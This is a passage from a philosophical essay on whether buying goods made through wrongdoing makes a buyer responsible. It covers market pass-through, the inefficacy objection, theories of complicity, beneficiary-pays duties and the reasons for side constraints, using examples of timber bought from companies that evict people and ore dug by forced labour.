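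Kaufmann and colleagues analyse this with a model of two goods that are equally useful but cause different amounts of harm. At first they assume that each person buys exactly one unit and chooses only which kind. There is always an equilibrium in which both goods sell at the same price and production is the same as if nobody cared about the harm. If everyone else buys whatever is cheaper, a person who switches to the less harmful good causes someone else to switch the other way. Knowing this, she won't pay extra for it either.

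When the clean good is only slightly cleaner, or its producers can hardly expand, this is the only equilibrium. When the difference in harm is large enough and some people care very little about it, there is also a second equilibrium, in which the clean good costs more and some people willingly pay for it. Kaufmann and colleagues find that the second equilibrium is better for society, but their model does not determine which of the two a market will reach.

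If people also choose how much to buy, even buying clean goods can cause harm. Suppose that when the price of ore rises by £1, clean mines produce one more tonne, tainted mines produce three more, and other customers buy one less. Buying one extra tonne then raises the price by 20p, so clean mines produce 0.2 tonnes more, tainted mines produce 0.6 tonnes more, and other customers buy 0.2 tonnes less. These changes are the same whichever kind of ore the buyer chooses, so a constrained agent that buys only from clean mines causes as much forbidden digging as one that buys from tainted mines, even though it never pays a tainted mine.

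How far real markets behave this way depends on how many buyers are indifferent between the goods, and has to be checked against trade records. The agent can avoid the problem by using less ore, or by using its own slow method to dig ore that nobody would otherwise have dug. Either option gives up what trade was supposed to recover. Kingston (2020), in *Shopping with a Conscience?*, suggests that ordinary shoppers, who seldom know where goods come from, could instead ignore a product's origin and spend the time and money saved on tackling the wrong directly.

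### What buyers believe about their own effect

The harm a market causes depends partly on how much its buyers think they reduce that harm by buying less. In Kaufmann and colleagues' main model, which has one good, each buyer cares about the harm the good causes and correctly estimates the pass-through, q. She buys until her last unit is worth only the price plus k × q to her, where k is what she would pay to prevent the harm from one unit. If k is £10 and q is 0.75, she behaves as if each unit cost £7.50 more than it does.

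Such buyers purchase less than selfish people would, so the price and the harm are both lower. But they still buy too much, even if each values the harm at its full cost to society. If they all raised cattle on their own land, a person who ate less would not cause her neighbours to eat more, and she would count the whole £10. In a market she counts only £7.50, because she knows others will buy some of what she gives up.

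The belief that restraint is pointless can also be self-fulfilling. Kaufmann and colleagues imagine travellers who value a 1,000 km flight to a holiday resort, and value longer flights only a little more. If everyone expects the others to fly 1,000 km almost regardless of the fare, each traveller can see that flying less will reduce the total distance flown, and is willing to hold back. But holding back looks pointless if they expect others to fly much further whenever fares drop, so they all fly far.

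Kaufmann and colleagues also asked 2,000 American consumers what would happen to worldwide consumption if they changed their own, for instance by using 200 gallons less fuel a year. About 54% expected the total to change by exactly as much as their own consumption, 38% expected a smaller change, and 7% expected a larger one. The questions were hypothetical and the sample contained too many graduates and Democrats, but reweighting it did not change the results. In a separate question, half the respondents would pay to reduce their own contribution to a harm only if that reduced the total harm, while 19% would pay just as much even if the total stayed the same.

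In the model, a buyer who wrongly believes that pass-through is 1 behaves like one who cares about her own act and ignores its effect on the market. Both count the whole £10. In a market with a single good, such buyers produce a better outcome than buyers who know the true pass-through, and if k equals the full social cost, such buyers purchase exactly the right amount. So following a rule against buying can lead to better consequences than carefully calculating them.

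But this can reverse when there are two goods. Suppose second-hand clothes are in fixed supply, while factories can make any number of new ones at the same cost per item. Someone who thinks used clothes are harmless buys plenty of them, and each one she buys leads another shopper to buy something new instead. The outcome is worst when there are just enough such buyers to use up the second-hand supply, but not enough to raise its price.

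### Whether a single purchase can matter

Most of the 38% in the survey who expected a reduced effect thought their own restraint would have no effect at all. Philosophers have developed this thought into the inefficacy objection, which holds that one person's purchase changes nothing in a large supply chain, so its consequences cannot make it wrong. Budolfson, in *Consumer Ethics, Food Ethics, and Beyond*, gives the example of a coffee shop whose managers force their staff to work on Thanksgiving. The managers will open next Thanksgiving whether or not you buy breakfast there this year. With beef, several businesses stand between the rancher and the shopper, and each has some waste or slack that can absorb a small change in sales.

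The usual reply appeals to thresholds. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, developing an argument that Peter Singer and Alastair Norcross had also made, considers a butcher who orders chickens in batches. If every fiftieth sale triggers an order for another 50 chickens, a shopper has a 1 in 50 chance of causing 50 chickens to be raised, so on average she causes one to be raised. She doesn't need to know the batch size, because a larger batch makes her less likely to trigger an order but makes the order proportionally larger. McMullen and Halteman estimate that the smallest adjustment a chicken company can make is to delay a delivery to one farm by a day. That amounts to about 900 birds, so the chance of a purchase triggering the adjustment would be roughly 1 in 900.

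Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, replies that a purchase that could trigger a batch of n products need not have a 1-in-n chance of doing so. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard will print 25,000 next month if he sells more than 18,000 this month. One sale could trigger 5,000 more T-shirts, but only if exactly 18,000 other people buy one. For the average effect to be one T-shirt, the chance of that would have to be 1 in 5,000. If monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the average effect is less than a ten-millionth of a T-shirt. A bell curve may underestimate the chance of unusually high sales, but the true figure would still be tiny.

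Budolfson thinks real supply chains are similar in the respect that matters. A supermarket reliably throws some meat away or sells it for dog food, and he argues that a shopper who knows about such buffers should conclude that she is very unlikely to be at a threshold. He adds that ranchers decide how many cattle to raise based mainly on their land, finances and the price of feed, so even a one-cent change in the price of cattle would have little effect on the size of their herds.

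His example does show that we cannot work out the average effect of a purchase from the existence of thresholds alone. But the example depends on a detail in a footnote: the T-shirts fall apart after a month, so no stock carries over. McMullen and Halteman observe that in an ordinary shop, an unsold chicken is still there when the grocer next places an order. A purchase that doesn't trigger an order today therefore brings the next one closer, whereas a vote in one election does not count towards the next.

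Waste does not have to weaken the effect of a purchase either. Isaacs and colleagues compare a shop that orders as many chickens as it expects to sell with one that always orders a thousand more. The second shop wastes far more meat, but each shop orders one fewer chicken when it expects to sell one fewer. McMullen and Halteman agree that most ranchers keep ranching when prices fall. The few who were already close to quitting are the ones who respond.

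Isaacs and colleagues also argue more generally that a single purchase is unlikely to have much less effect than the average. On Norwood and Lusk's estimate, if Americans bought a million more chickens in a week, at shops all over the country, farmers would raise about 760,000 more. Each purchase would therefore add 0.76 chickens on average, and if some added almost none, others would have to add more. But a million chickens is fewer than three per supermarket, so it is hard to see why the first of these purchases should have much less effect than the rest. The same reasoning applies to the worry that signals from purchases get lost along the supply chain. If only one signal in a hundred reached the farm, a million purchases would also have only a hundredth of the effect, and the evidence suggests otherwise.

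Isaacs and colleagues do not need to assume that the purchases are alike. They calculate that a shopper who knows total consumption only to within about 20 million chickens in 9.6 billion has an average effect of at least 0.68 of a chicken, because she can't tell whether she is near a threshold. Her average effect would be close to zero only if, like Richard's customers, she could predict sales very precisely and knew that they would stay away from every threshold.

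For ordinary commodities that many firms sell, the threshold reply seems to hold, though it shows only that the expected effect of buying a unit equals the pass-through, which may be less than a whole unit. The reply is weaker for a single seller with known habits, such as the coffee shop. Not everyone accepts it even for meat. Barrett and Raskoff (2023), in *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding*, call attempts to show that individual vegans have an effect unsuccessful or at best inconclusive. Schwarz (2025), in *The inefficacy objection and new ethical veganism*, suggests that replies to the objection may be better at showing that abstaining is good than that it is obligatory.

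The philosopher Julia Nefsky accepts that a purchase's expected effect can differ from the average, and looks for a reason to act that doesn't depend on the expected effect. She argues that someone who gives up meat may help prevent harm even if her choice doesn't change how much harm occurs. Similarly, someone who joins a crowd pushing a stranded car helps move it, even if the others might have managed without her. This argument gives people a reason to take part, but no way to compare the harm in buying one shipload of timber with the harm in buying ten. Whether a buyer can be complicit without contributing causally at all is a separate question.

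### Buyers large enough to move the market

An agent that outsources to keep up with its rivals probably buys much more than a single shopper does. It may be a state or a large company whose suppliers plan around its regular orders. If such an agent bought 5,000 T-shirts a month, Richard's sales would rise from about 15,000 to about 20,000, and he would print 25,000. The buffer that made a single customer's purchase irrelevant would run out after about 3,000 shirts. The inefficacy objection is therefore a much weaker defence of a large constrained agent than of a shopper.

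The replacement argument also weakens as the buyer grows, because there are fewer other buyers to take up what it doesn't buy. If the buyer accounts for a share b of all purchases, the demand elasticity in the formula is multiplied by 1 − b. With the elasticities in the million-tonne example, pass-through is 0.75 for a tiny buyer, about 0.86 for a buyer with half the market, and about 0.94 for a buyer with 80%.

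Being part of a large group is different from being a large buyer. In the ore example, when the constrained group is the majority and trades, its rivals dig 60 units of ore and sell it 20. If one member of the majority stops buying and digs its own ore, another member buys the unit it gave up, and the rivals dig as much as before, so each member's pass-through is zero. But if the whole majority stops buying, the rivals dig only 30 units. Forbidden digging falls by 30 units, more than the 20 the majority had been buying, because the rivals are now poorer and build fewer machines for themselves.

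So each member could truthfully say that its own purchases caused no digging, even though the members' purchases together caused half of all the digging. A single agent that controlled all the majority's hours could not truthfully say that about its purchases.

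## Philosophical argument: when a buyer is complicit

A member of that majority might conclude that it bears no responsibility for the digging. That follows only if complicity in a wrong requires making a difference to it, and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

### Taking part without making a difference

Kutz (2007) argues in *Causeless complicity* that an accomplice need not have any effect on the crime. In one of his examples, a New Zealand case from 1987, a man called Larkin overheard people at a party talking about robbing a liquor store. Without telling them, he stood outside the store, ready to shout if the police came. He arrived after the burglary was over, so the court convicted him only as an accessory after the fact. But Kutz holds that if Larkin had arrived in time, he would have been an accomplice, even if somebody else had shouted the warning first.

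On this view, causation matters when lawmakers decide which kinds of help to prohibit. They prohibit keeping watch for burglars because it tends to help burglars. A particular lookout is then an accomplice if his help could have made a difference, whether or not it did.

His intention ties him to the crime. In an earlier book, *Complicity*, Kutz stated the general principle that people who intentionally take part in what others do are accountable for it, however little difference they make. He had in mind cases like the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War, which would have been just as destructive if any one crew had not flown. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, reduces Kutz's account of acting together to two conditions. The participants must have roughly the same goal, and each must voluntarily do something meant to contribute to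 it. An airman who hates the raid, and flies only because he fears a dishonourable discharge, still meets both conditions.

Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, objects that Kutz's account spreads accountability too widely. She imagines Manu, who overhears that his workmates want to play rugby in a park. Some people are having a picnic on the pitch, so he shouts at them to move, kicks their plates away and spits in their salad. Manu has taken part in the game in Kutz's sense, because he meant to help it happen. Kutz also writes that when people's intentions overlap in this way, what each does represents the will of the others. That seems to make the workmates accountable for the spitting, which is hard to believe.

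Lawford-Smith accepts that Kutz could repair the principle by making Manu accountable for the game without making the players accountable for Manu. But she thinks the repaired version doesn't apply to ordinary shoppers, because the company commits the wrong done in a sweatshop, and its customers mean to buy shirts, not to contribute to exploiting anyone. Katz agrees, and rejects other philosophers' attempts to show that a shopper joins in with the company's staff or its other customers.

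The objection is weaker against a buyer with a standing contract. Such a buyer and a timber company do share the goal of getting timber to the buyer every month, and the company evicts people in pursuit of it. The workmates seem innocent largely because they didn't know what Manu was doing. If he had cleared the pitch like that every week, and they had found out and kept turning up to play, it would be less strange to hold them accountable. A buyer that knows how its supplier gets land is in roughly that position.

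### Acting through someone else

Gardner (2007) claims in *Complicity and Causality* that accomplices always make a difference, and that they make it through the principal, the main wrongdoer. Someone who pays a hitman causes a death, but she is not the killer, because her payment leads to the death only through the hitman's act of killing. Gardner thinks there are many such wrongs, including torture and enslavement, that a person cannot commit by getting somebody else to do them.

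In Gardner's view, each of us is responsible only for our own acts, but these include contributing to what other people do. So a constrained agent that orders an eviction hasn't evicted anyone, but it still has to answer for causing the eviction.

Philosophers disagree about how much an agent should care about such contributions. Some think it should care more about wrongs it would commit itself. Gardner thinks avoiding wrongdoing is everyone's concern, whoever would commit it. But he allows that people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's, so it often makes sense to concentrate on their own.

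Gardner also has a reply to the replacement argument that does not depend on pass-through. An arms dealer says that if he didn't sell the weapons, someone else would. Even if a competitor would have delivered the same weapons on the same day, the dealer has made his own sales and prevented his competitor's. Gardner argues that he can't treat these as cancelling out, because he is responsible for his own sales in a way that he isn't for his competitor's. He could use the competitor's sales to justify his own only if he sold weapons in order to prevent those sales, and he plainly doesn't. Likewise, a timber buyer could use the purchases others would have made to justify its own only if it bought the timber to stop them from buying it.

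This seems right about what the dealer can say in his defence. It is a weaker guide to how serious his wrong is, because the same number of weapons change hands either way.

Unneeded help works similarly. Someone who lent a burglar a crowbar has still contributed to the burglary that took place, even if the burglar would have found another way in without it. If the burglar never uses the crowbar and is no bolder for having it, Gardner would presumably say that the lender tried to help and failed, which may be wrong but isn't complicity. Kutz would count the lender as an accomplice, because the crowbar might have been useful. The disagreement rarely matters for a buyer who deals directly with the wrongdoer, since the wrongdoer at least gets the money. It could matter for a shopper at the end of a long supply chain.

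### Grading a contribution

An agent deciding how to trade needs to know whether a purchase would make it complicit, and how complicit. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin offer a way to work this out in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). On their account, an agent is complicit if it voluntarily does something that contributes causally to another agent's wrong, and knows or should know that it is doing so. It doesn't have to want the wrong to happen.

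They grade the blameworthiness of a complicit act by how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the agent is for contributing, how large the contribution is, and how far the agent shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Responsibility depends on whether the agent acted voluntarily, knew it was contributing, and knew that what it contributed to was wrong. An agent that disapproves of the wrong is less blameworthy than one that shares the wrongdoer's purpose, but they do not accept disapproval as an excuse, because they regard it as the least one can expect of anybody.

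The size of the contribution is itself a weighted average of six factors, on a scale from 0 to 100:

- how likely the act is to be essential to the wrong, and to how much of it
- how close the act is to the wrong
- whether the agent can undo it
- whether the agent does it repeatedly
- whether the agent helps to make the plan or only goes along with it
- whether the agent and the wrongdoer respond to each other

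Lepora and Goodin then multiply the contribution by the badness of the wrong. To use invented figures, an agent that contributes 1% to a wrong of badness 1,000 acts worse than one that contributes 50% to a wrong of badness 10. Brock (2016), in *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation*, cites their example of a postman who simply delivered letters for the Nazis. He contributed very little to the Holocaust, but it was so bad that he might still be highly blameworthy.

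The result measures only the case against the act, and an overall judgement also depends on the alternatives. Oskar Schindler made armaments for the Nazi regime, but he used his factory to save more than 1,200 Jewish workers from deportation. Lepora and Goodin think he was complicit but did the right thing.

They separate complicity from joint wrongdoing, in which the parties agree on the wrong or carry out a shared plan. Lawford-Smith thinks ordinary shoppers are never joint wrongdoers, because companies don't consult them, but that the few customers of very expensive fashion houses may influence production enough to count as conspiring in it. A state that orders a large part of a mine's output is much more like these customers than like someone buying a T-shirt.

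### Shoppers and sweatshops

Using Lepora and Goodin's categories, Lawford-Smith finds many shoppers complicit in at least two ways. They connive in the exploitation if they deliberately overlook it, and they condone it if their purchases express a willingness to forgive it. But a shopper may be doing neither if she buys a sweatshop shirt because she can't afford another kind, or because she already devotes all her moral effort to another cause, such as climate change.

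Lawford-Smith adds a causal form of complicity, based on the threshold argument that a person who shops regularly can expect some of her purchases to trigger a new order from the factory. This form of complicity doesn't depend on what the purchase expresses.

Brock focuses on severe cases, such as factories that expose workers to chemicals known to cause leukaemia. She concludes that well-off consumers who buy the products are often culpably complicit, because the wrong is grave, they usually have other options (less often with phones and laptops), and they can be expected to know in general how such goods are made.

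She also answers the defence that sweatshops offer people better jobs than they could otherwise get. Suppose a university pays teaching assistants for 20 minutes' work on each essay when marking one takes at least 40. A graduate student may be wise to accept the contract, but the university is still exploiting her. Similarly, buying from a sweatshop may be better for the workers than not buying, but the buyer still contributes to their exploitation. The defence doesn't apply to evictions or forced labour, because the victims would be better off if the wrongdoers left them alone.

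Brock and Lawford-Smith apply Lepora and Goodin's framework to much the same shoppers but disagree about several steps. The framework has a category for people who keep company with wrongdoers. Lawford-Smith thinks it makes little sense to talk of keeping company with a corporation, while Brock thinks brand loyalty can count. Lawford-Smith expects a consumer's contribution to score highly because purchases are frequent and hard to undo, even though they are seldom central to the wrong and the consumer plans nothing. Katz thinks one purchase in a large market contributes very little. The formula helps organise these judgements, but people who use it can still reach quite different results.

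Katz is interested in purchases that change nothing. In his first example, Aisha finds Bob's stall in a shopping mall. Bob owns the enslaved children who make his dresses, and he might notice if she didn't buy one. In the second, Carla shops at Big Box, a chain whose other customers buy a million slave-made dresses a year. The chain would stop stocking them only if sales fell below about ten thousand. If complicity required making a difference, Aisha could avoid it by buying a slave-made dress at Big Box instead.

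Katz thinks Carla still contributes. He imagines ten thousand strangers who each throw a rock at a man at once, when ten rocks would be enough to kill him. No single rock makes a difference, but it would be odd to say that none of the throwers caused his death. Similarly, if a motion needs three votes to pass and four people vote for it, each vote is part of the set that carried the motion, even though any one of the four could have stayed at home. Lepora and Goodin reach the same conclusion by asking whether an act would have been necessary in some similar situation, such as one in which most of the rocks missed.

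The members of the ore-buying majority are in Carla's position, so on Katz's view each of them is complicit in the digging.

Carla's contribution is still minute, and multiplying by it makes her only slightly blameworthy, even when the wrong is slavery. Katz therefore looks for reasons against buying the dress that don't weaken as her contribution gets smaller. If Carla believes that slavery is an egregious wrong, buying the dress compromises her integrity. Buying it also shows some disregard for the people who made it, though he thinks this is closer to an offence against them than to a clear moral wrong.

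His verdict depends on how much it would cost Carla to avoid the purchase. If a fairly made dress costs the same, she should buy that one. If it costs three times as much and her family is short of money, she may buy the slave-made dress. If she could comfortably pay the higher price, he leans towards thinking she should, but he is not sure. An agent that outsources to stay competitive would say that it, too, would lose a lot by avoiding the purchase. But a buyer of timber by the shipload also contributes far more to the wrongdoing than Carla does.

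### Whether the product needs the harm

Budolfson, in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, assumes for the sake of argument that a single purchase affects nobody, and asks what could still be wrong with it. He thinks that an appeal to complicity alone would rule out too much. Oil companies routinely commit serious abuses, and almost everything in a shop was transported using their fuel, so a strict rule against involvement in harm would forbid us to buy practically anything.

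He proposes that the reason not to buy a product gets stronger the more essential the harm is to it. To judge how essential the harm is, we ask how much the world would have to change for someone to get the same product without it. We hold the laws of nature fixed and, less strictly, the available technology. The bigger the change, the more essential the harm.

Suppose criminals who commit atrocities control the avocado trade. Budolfson thinks that buying avocados need not be seriously wrong, because the trade could change hands and the avocados would be the same. Buying them would be very different if they were a variety engineered to grow well only when watered with human blood.

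He tries to show that more than the quantity of harm matters. One skin cream contains a substance that its makers can get only by killing people, though one death is enough for 100,000 bottles. Another works almost as well and has ordinary ingredients, but the suppliers and oil companies behind it do just as much harm per bottle. If one person's purchase makes no difference to either harm, someone who needs a cream should still choose the second. Most people would probably agree, although some may doubt that the purchase makes no difference.

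The reason not to buy a product can also remain after the wrongdoer is gone. Budolfson compares soap made from the bodies of people the Nazis killed with ordinary watches the regime produced without slave labour. Buying either today can't help the regime, but he thinks there is a strong reason to avoid buying the soap but not the watches. Changes in technology can weaken the reason. In 1942, researchers could gain certain medical knowledge only by experimenting on people, as the Nazis did. Researchers could now gain it in other ways, so he thinks there is no longer a strong reason not to use it.

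This is less encouraging for outsourcing than it first looks. People can produce timber without evictions and ore without forced labour, but Budolfson adds that harm becomes more essential to a product when the producer's business plan depends on it. A sweatshop that chains people to their sewing machines is worse in this respect than one that pays badly for long hours. A timber company that could survive only by clearing villages would resemble the first sweatshop.

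How essential the harm is also depends on what the buyer is trying to get. The constrained agent in the earlier example could dig its own ore in two hours a unit, so the forbidden method isn't essential to having ore. But the agent buys from its rivals to save time, and it saves time only because they use the forbidden method. If the purchase succeeds only when it saves time, the harm seems highly essential to its success. Budolfson's measure allows either description of the purchase.

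On either description, the proposal is hardest on the agent when it most needs to trade. If nobody knows a clean way to make something, the agent can only buy it from wrongdoers, and that is also when the harm is most essential.

### What someone owes for benefiting

An agent may contribute nothing to a wrong and still gain from it, like the agent that uses the logging road its rival built. In *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*, Butt defends the beneficiary pays principle, which holds that benefiting from an injustice, even involuntarily, can be enough to create a duty to others to help put it right. Butt accepts that defenders of the principle have to explain which benefits create this duty.

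Barry and Wiens argue in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm* that innocently benefiting from a wrong doesn't by itself create a duty to its victims, but that receiving and keeping the benefit does if it helps their harm continue. Suppose a timber company gives an evicted family's field to a neighbour. The family stays landless for as long as he keeps it, so he has a duty to them. Another neighbour who merely enjoys the quiet after the family has gone has no such duty, because his enjoyment isn't keeping anyone off the land. Using the road probably creates no duty either, unless the traffic helps stop people from returning.

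In *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, Goodin and Barry consider how much a beneficiary owes. The case is easier when she can return what she received to its rightful owner, as the first neighbour can. Often she can't, for instance because she has already burned the timber. Everything she gained is then part of what she owes, and if that doesn't fully compensate the victims, somebody has to decide how to share the remaining cost. Goodin and Barry include public funds among the possible sources.

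Another question is who should receive the money. *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* contrasts two answers. Under the beneficiary pays principle, the beneficiary owes a duty to the victims of the injustice that produced the benefit. The other view puts tainted gains into society's general funds, which is easier to apply when a buyer gets ore from a hundred mines and can't tell whose labour produced it. But if the mines are abroad, the buyer's society would collect the money, and the miners might get none of it.

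The discussion so far concerns innocent people, but buyers usually choose to benefit. In *Intending to benefit from wrongdoing*, Goodin and Pasternak (2016) argue that people are not always innocent even if they contributed nothing to the wrongdoing and couldn't have avoided the benefit. Lawford-Smith reports that Pasternak also argues that someone who knowingly seeks out a tainted benefit may owe the victims more than she gained.

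If a buyer had a duty to give up its whole gain, outsourcing would not help it stay competitive. In the ore economy, the small constrained group would have to hand over the value of the ten extra machines it builds by trading. The victims would be better off than if the group had refused to trade, provided that compensation outweighed the extra digging, but the group would be no better off. On Barry and Wiens's narrower view, an innocent beneficiary might keep much of its gain, but a regular buyer that knows its supplier's methods could hardly claim to be innocent.

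### The denial that trade makes anyone complicit

The central claim of *Against Market Complicity* is that trade does not make us responsible for decisions we have no power to make. The essay rejects the view that each party to a trade bears some responsibility for what the other does. On that view, a shopper who buys sweatshop clothes is guilty of abusing the workers, and an employer is guilty if an employee uses her health insurance to end a pregnancy. The essay concludes that employers should leave their employees' moral choices alone and that sellers should serve customers whose religious or moral views differ from their own. It also suggests that consumer boycotts are unlikely to achieve much unless they make political demands.

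This has a good deal in its favor. Markets allow people with very different values to cooperate, which would be much harder if they had to approve of how their trading partners lived. Budolfson's point about oil shows how far the responsibility would spread. Some accounts of complicity also come close to the doctrine the essay attacks. Katz, for example, accepts that someone who buys an ethically made product from Big Box may still be contributing to its wrongs elsewhere.

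The best reply is that a buyer is responsible for deciding whether to buy, which is within its power. According to Gardner, the timber company is responsible for evicting people and the buyer for helping to bring the evictions about, and neither takes over the other's responsibility.

This doesn't imply that employers are responsible for how their employees live. An employer pays for work, and normally pays the same however the employee uses her wages or insurance, so the payment gives her no reason to choose one use over another. (People also disagree about whether ending a pregnancy is wrong, and an employer can't be complicit in an act that isn't wrong.) But a timber buyer pays for what the evictions produce, which gives the company a reason to carry out more of them.

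*A Critical Realist Model of Markets* responds to the objection that the market is too large for a buyer to have any real connection with distant producers. It describes a market as a social structure, a long chain of positions that shapes people's decisions by creating restrictions, opportunities and incentives. It also claims that mainstream economics lacks the tools to identify the causal link between consumers and distant harms, but pass-through, an ordinary calculation in mainstream economics, measures such a link.

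The larger a buyer is, the less it can deny having power over the seller's decisions. A shopper can't dictate how a clothing chain treats its workers, but a state that buys a third of a company's timber can refuse to pay unless the company stops evicting people. If the state keeps buying without demanding this, it can't say that it had no power over the evictions.

### The four forms of outsourcing compared

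The table applies the main accounts to the timber example, assuming that the buyer knows about the evictions.

| | Kutz | Gardner | Lepora and Goodin | Budolfson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering the clearance of a valley | Complicit | Complicit | A joint wrongdoer, which is usually worse | Strong reason not to, since the order requires an eviction |
| Buying timber every month | Complicit if buyer and seller share a goal | Complicit in evictions that the purchases help to bring about | Complicit, and more so the larger the buyer | Depends on how far the seller's business needs evictions |
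| Buying only existing stock | Usually not complicit | Not complicit in past evictions | Not complicit in past evictions, but complicit in any that the purchase foreseeably encourages | As for monthly purchases, since effects don't matter |
| Using the logging road without paying | Not complicit | Not complicit, but possibly wrong for another reason | Not complicit, unless using it signals approval | Weak reason not to, since roads don't need evictions |

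The accounts agree that a buyer that orders an eviction shares responsibility for it. Even *Against Market Complicity* seems to offer the buyer no defence, because the decision was partly its own. The accounts also mostly agree that using the road is not complicity. Gardner thinks that foreign companies that profit from cheap infrastructure built by slave labour may be compounding a wrong, but he warns that calling this complicity can be misleading.

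It is less clear whether buying existing stock makes a buyer complicit. Kutz sees a limited case for holding people responsible when they endorse a past wrong, if the endorsement makes repetition more likely. He developed this argument for the US government lawyers who wrote memos defending the torture of prisoners. Some of that torture may have happened before they wrote the memos. Buying a warehouse of stock from a company that is still clearing land might be a similar endorsement. Buying it from an owner who has left the business would not be, unless the purchase might encourage other companies. Unusually, Budolfson's reason applies equally to both purchases, because it doesn't depend on encouraging anyone.

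The accounts differ most on regular purchases. A buyer that wanted to escape Kutz's principle could give up its monthly contract and buy the same amount of timber anonymously on the open market. It would then no longer share a goal with any particular seller. This would change very little on Gardner's account or on Lepora and Goodin's, because the companies clearing the land would still be responding to the buyer's demand.

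## Philosophical argument: whether buying defeats the purpose of the constraint

A buyer that is complicit in evictions may still have good reason not to carry them out itself, depending on why it refused to. Philosophers have offered several reasons for keeping side constraints, and these lead to different verdicts on the four forms of outsourcing: ordering the act, buying its product regularly, buying only existing stock, and benefiting without paying.

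### Responsibility for one's own acts

One common view is that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* calls theories built on this idea agent-centred. They tell each person to avoid acting wrongly herself, even if the world gets worse as a result. Thomas Nagel defended constraints in this spirit in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* says he appealed to the importance of the personal point of view.

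An agent with this rationale might be free to buy anything, since its rival does the evicting, but that depends on what counts as the agent's own wrongdoing. Ordering an eviction is a good test case.

One version of the constraint, which goes back to Aquinas, forbids intending an evil, either as an end or as a means. An agent that hires a rival to clear a valley intends the clearance, so it may not place the order. An agent that buys a shipload of timber every month expects evictions but doesn't aim at them, since its plan would work just as well if the rival found an empty forest. It may therefore buy if enough good comes of it. Old stock and the logging road raise no difficulty. A buyer could try to defend the order to clear the valley by saying that it only wants wood and merely predicts an eviction. This manoeuvre is sometimes called "avoision", and a standard complaint against rules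 about intention is that they make it too easy.

Another version forbids causing an evil, and holds that someone who merely enables or aids a wrongdoer does not cause the wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who drives terrorists to where they can kill a policeman, because they will otherwise kill her family. On this version she may drive them, but she may not shoot the policeman herself, even to save her family. If hiring someone also counts as merely enabling him, this version permits even the order, provided enough good comes of it. So does a version that forbids only evils the agent both intends and causes.

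But hiring someone to do harm seems different from driving them to do it. The terrorists had already decided to kill the policeman, whereas a company with no plans for the valley evicts the people who live there because a customer asked. Hardly anyone believes that a woman who hires a killer is innocent of the murder, and a theory that implies she is probably defines responsibility too narrowly.

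Bernard Williams's discussion of responsibility in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973, with J. J. C. Smart) supports the same conclusion. Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty local people. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot them all. A utilitarian holds Jim responsible for the twenty deaths if he refuses, because he could have prevented nineteen of them. Williams allows that Jim may be responsible in some sense, but denies that he makes Pedro shoot, because Pedro has his own intentions and projects and Jim's refusal only leaves him an opportunity.

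A buyer can't say this about an order, because the company had no project of clearing that valley until the buyer placed the order. A monthly purchase falls somewhere in between, because the company has its own project of selling timber, but the buyer keeps giving it the opportunity to do so.

Williams connects special responsibility with integrity, which involves acting from the commitments a person's life is built around, such as support for a cause or a hatred of cruelty. If an agent is committed to people being able to stay on their land, then paying for evictions every month goes against that commitment, whoever does the evicting. So a concern for integrity can rule out more purchases than a concern for who performs the act. It also depends more on the agent, since another buyer may have no such commitment.

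### The rights of the people harmed

Other philosophers, including Nozick and Frances Kamm, base constraints on the victim's rights. On an influential version of this view, nobody may use another person's body, labour or talents to produce a benefit without her consent. The test is whether the benefit would have been available if the victim had not been there. A surgeon who kills a healthy patient to give the patient's organs to five others fails the test, because without the patient there would be no organs. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five workers towards one passes it, because the five would also have survived if the other track had been empty.

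Ore dug by forced labour fails the test because the buyer benefits from work the miners never agreed to do. That counts against ordering the ore and buying it every month. It may also count against buying old stock, which comes from the same labour, though it is debatable whether someone who buys the ore years later is still using the miners. The same doubt applies to driving on a road that forced labourers built.

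By contrast, when the company evicts the families, it harms them without using them. The timber would have been there if they had never lived in the valley, and it would have been cheaper to cut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of this right need some other explanation of why such harm is wrong.

For evictions, the obvious addition is that the families have a right to the land. If the trees still belong to them, anyone who buys the timber, whether by order, by monthly contract or from a warehouse, takes something of theirs. Driving a truck along a road through their valley uses their land without permission. So this rationale can forbid all four forms of outsourcing, even where buying causes no further evictions.

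But people can waive their rights. In the story about Jim, the people against the wall beg him to accept the captain's offer. If evicted families asked customers to keep buying, perhaps because the company had agreed to pay them a share of each sale, an objection based on the families' rights would be much weaker. Their wishes would matter less to an agent that mainly wanted to avoid doing wrong itself.

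### Fewer wrongs in total

An agent might refuse to evict people simply because it wants fewer evictions. Nozick contrasted this kind of goal with a side constraint. But an agent with this goal might still adopt a rule against evicting anyone, because it expects to make mistakes if it judges each case separately.

Whether a purchase is justified then depends on pass-through. Placing an order usually causes another eviction, so it is hard to justify unless it prevents something worse. Monthly purchases add evictions in proportion to pass-through, and the agent has to weigh those evictions against whatever good the timber does. Buying old stock is harmless if its owner has left the business and the sale doesn't encourage other sellers. Using the road is usually harmless too.

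Under this rationale, an agent that wants fewer wrongs has reason to prefer buying to doing only when buying causes fewer or milder wrongs. If pass-through is 1, a shipload that the agent buys causes as many evictions as one that it cuts itself. And if the agent would rehouse the families, while its rival would burn down their houses, the agent should do the evicting itself.

### Being safe to deal with

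A constraint can also reassure other people. Ord observes that a rigid rule against lying and breaking promises helps a person make deals, because others can rely on her word. He contrasts her with a consequentialist, who on most versions of the theory ought to break an unenforceable agreement when doing so has better results.

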